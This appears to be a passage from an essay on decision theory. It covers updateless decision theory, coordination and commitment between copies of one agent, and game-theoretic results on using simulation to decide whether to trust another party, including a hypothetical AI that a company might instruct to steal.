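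Dai revised updateless decision theory to handle this game, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out both versions. In the original, an agent that receives input X gives each possible answer Y the value

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

Here E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability the agent gives to E if it answers Y on seeing X. A copy who sees 1 therefore has to estimate what the copy who sees 2 will answer, and the theory doesn't specify how. In the revised version, the agent evaluates whole policies f:

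EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The policy "answer A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2" is worth $20 in total, and so is the reverse policy. Both copies calculate this without using the number they saw, and they break the tie by the same rule, such as alphabetical order. Each then gives the answer that the chosen policy assigns to her number.

The revised theory succeeds by having both copies choose from the standpoint they had before observing anything. It doesn't explain how a copy who chooses from her own standpoint could rely on the other. Dai raised this problem in 2010, in the discussion under McAllister's post *UDT agents as deontologists*, with a game between two agents who are identical except that they want different things. One gets 5 and the other gets 4 if they make different choices, but both get nothing if they make the same choice. Dai saw no principled way for them to settle who gets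 the 5. If each chose by tossing a coin, they would average only 2.25 each.

Nesov replied that the agent before observation clearly controls both copies, because both carry out the policy it chooses. But Nesov found it "far from clear" how a copy that has seen one thing could control a copy that has seen another. Nesov still expected a solution that didn't go back to the agent's standpoint before observation, since two agents who were never the same person can face the same problem.

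McAllister proposed beliefs that would lead copies following the original theory to win Dai's number game. If the copy who sees 1 is certain that the other will answer B, and the copy who sees 2 is certain that the other will answer A, each gives the right answer. Nesov objected that a theory has to explain how the copies would arrive at these beliefs. The objection also applies to a copy who assumes that her pressing is strong evidence that the other presses too. She needs to support that assumption with facts about how they both decide.

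Copies have an advantage over strangers in games like Dai's because they know the same conventions. Both might think of giving the larger share to the copy in the blue room because "blue" comes before "red" in the alphabet. Once each expects the other to follow this rule, neither gains by breaking it. With the two buttons, the copies can easily work out the deal, but each still saves $10 by breaking it.

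### When the other copy has already chosen

Correlation gives a copy no reason to help once she has learned what the other did. Suppose the copy in the red room chooses on Monday and the copy in the blue room chooses on Tuesday. If the second copy finds $100 in her account, she knows that the first copy pressed, and her own choice won't change that. She therefore keeps her $10, as she also does if she finds nothing. The first copy can foresee this, so she has no reason to press either.

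If the second copy has to choose before checking her account, her choice is still evidence about the first copy's. Suppose the probability that the money is there is 0.8 higher if she presses than if she doesn't. She then expects to be $70 better off if she presses, so the deal can hold.

*Notes on can you control the past* describes a similar limit. Its account would allow two copies of one person at different times to control parts of each other's lives, but this control extends to the later copy's past only where she has not yet observed it. Once she has observed it, the two are no longer true copies.

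Christiano's creature, whose aims change every midnight, faces this problem each day. Monday's creature can leave something useful for Tuesday's, but Tuesday's can't send anything back, so they can't trade in the ordinary way. Christiano suggested two other reasons for Tuesday's creature to cooperate. First, if its choice is correlated with Monday's, then helping Wednesday's creature is evidence that Monday's creature helped it. Second, Monday's creature may have predicted what Tuesday's would do and helped in the hope of getting something in return, in which case Tuesday's creature should create some of the beauty that Monday's valued.

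A reader objected that neither reason would persuade an ordinary EDT agent to help if it already knew how helpful Monday's creature had been. Suppose each day's creature can give up 1 unit to give the next day's creature 2. Before Tuesday's creature looks around, helping is worthwhile if it raises the probability of help from Monday's creature by more than 0.5. Once it has seen what Monday's creature left, it would give up 1 unit by helping and gain nothing. The reader thought it would cooperate only if it was still unsure about Monday's help, or if it cared enough about worlds that seemed not to be real. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for updateless agents, or for agents who suspect that they exist in someone's imagination.

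If the same aims returned every week, the creatures could cooperate in a more familiar way. Wednesday's creature could reward Tuesday's creature for its help by leaving something for the following Tuesday. Ana's copies can't do this if they never deal with each other again.

### Binding oneself before looking

A copy can keep a commitment even after it has looked, and many people seem to have commitment in mind when they recommend taking one box. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class followed EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both.

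How early a copy must commit depends on her decision theory. Suppose only the red room has a button, and Ana can use a device that will make her press it if she finds herself there.

| When she can bind herself | Selfish follower of CDT | Selfish follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the copying | Binds herself (average gain $45) | Binds herself (average gain $45) |
| After the copying, eyes still shut | Refuses (average loss $5) | Binds herself (average gain $45) |
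| After seeing red walls | Refuses (certain loss $10) | Refuses (certain loss $10) |

Before the copying, Ana cares about both of the people she will become, and one decision binds them both. After the copying, a copy with her eyes shut has an even chance of being in the red room. Under CDT, binding herself may cost her $10 and does nothing to bind the other copy. Under EDT, she expects the other copy to make the same choice because they are in exactly the same position, so if she binds herself, she also has an even chance of gaining $100.

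A commitment is therefore useless to a follower of CDT if she makes it after the copies have separated, just as it is useless if she makes it after a predictor has made its forecast.

If Ana binds herself early, she may not foresee every situation, and the device may be expensive. With one button, she should pay up to $45 per copy for the device and leave her copies unbound if it costs more.

Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether people can bind themselves by resolving to do something. One said that this only requires running a simple procedure in one's head, and that anybody can follow the instruction "take one box". Others replied that people's resolutions often turn out weaker than they expected.

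Even a weak resolution can be valuable. Suppose Ana resolves to leave the small box, and she has a 70% chance of keeping to this if she sees an empty big box and, independently, a 70% chance if she sees a full one. The predictor learns from its simulations what she would do in each case. She has a 49% chance of leaving the small box in both cases, and the real copy then gets $10,000. She has a 30% chance of taking it when the big box is empty, and the real copy then gets $1,000. Otherwise she gets nothing. Her winnings average $5,200, compared with $1,000 if selfish copies choose for themselves. The resolution is worth making if the chance of keeping it is above 10% in each case.

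A copy is more likely to keep a commitment if she values keeping it. *UDT agents as deontologists* suggests seeing an updateless agent as one that cares only about doing what its built-in rule counts as right. When it pays in Nesov's game after tails, it has lost nothing by its own standard, because it did the right thing. It doesn't need the consolation of a prize in another possible world. One commenter objected that any possible agent could be interpreted this way. That is a fair criticism of the account as an explanation of updateless choice, but a copy who really cares about keeping deals is still easier to rely on than one who has to estimate each time how closely the other's choice is linked to hers. She needs to have this aim before she looks, because a selfish copy in the red room has no reason to adopt it.

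### Simulating the other party

One party can also come to trust another by simulating how it will behave before dealing with it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and could let a company's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company share equally. But the company could instruct the AI to steal everything. Alice expects this, so she leaves her money in the bank and neither side gains.

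Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. If she always simulated it, the company would always have the AI cooperate, and Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted it blindly, the company would have it steal. In the equilibrium with cooperation, Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI blindly, while the company instructs it to steal 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

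Alice simulates five times in six at any price between zero and $20,000, because this rate makes stealing and cooperating equally profitable for the company. A lower price doesn't change how often she simulates, but it makes the company steal less often, only 1% of the time at $1,000. There is still another equilibrium in which Alice walks away, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

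In some games, a lack of trust in one party is the only obstacle. If that party could openly commit to an act, both parties would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in all such games, except some with awkward ties, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

In other games, simulation can make both parties worse off. In one example, two people can start a business and earn 100 each, and one of them then protects her savings with a four-letter password. If the other can easily simulate how she chooses the password, he can steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns anything.

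The general result also assumes that the simulation reveals exactly what the other party will do. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, suppose instead that it reveals only probabilities. Alice now deals with Bob, who acts through a robot. Cooperation earns them $20,000 each, while theft costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid for a simulation, she will trust the robot if it cooperates slightly more than five times in six, so Bob has no reason to make it cooperate more often. But at that rate, trusting the robot earns her almost nothing on average, which doesn't cover the cost of the simulation, so she walks away, as she would have done if she couldn't simulate the robot.

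Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose a safer arrangement earns them $10,000 each if the robot cooperates and limits her loss to $25,000 if it steals. Alice then prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the rate at 88% or higher. At 88%, trusting the robot is worth about $5,900 to Alice, which is enough to pay for a cheap simulation. In equilibrium, Bob usually submits this robot but occasionally submits one that always steals, and Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating it.

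Randomness also solves the password problem, because a simulation that shows only probabilities doesn't reveal a randomly chosen password. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so there is probably no quick general test.

Christiano's predictor is in a position like Alice's, since it tests the copies before deciding whether to fill the box. Simulation can support trust only if the simulated party can't tell that it is in a simulation and is the same as the party the simulator later deals with. Ana's copies meet both conditions. But in Alice's case, the company chooses the AI's behaviour in advance and collects the profit itself, whereas a selfish copy at the empty box chooses after seeing that it is empty, and the profit goes to someone else.

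With a button in each room, letting one copy simulate the other before choosing wouldn't help. Alice wants to trust the AI once she knows that it will cooperate, whereas a copy who knows that the other will press still saves $10 by not pressing. The copy also loses any reason to press that correlation might have given her, because her choice is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't already know.

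She could do better by following a fixed rule of pressing if and only if her simulation of the other copy presses. If the other copy knew she followed this rule, that copy could spend $10 on pressing and get $100 in return. But a selfish copy who could reconsider after seeing the result would keep her $10, so she has to commit to the rule before she runs the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues mention related research in which players hand their decisions to programs that cooperate by simulating each other.
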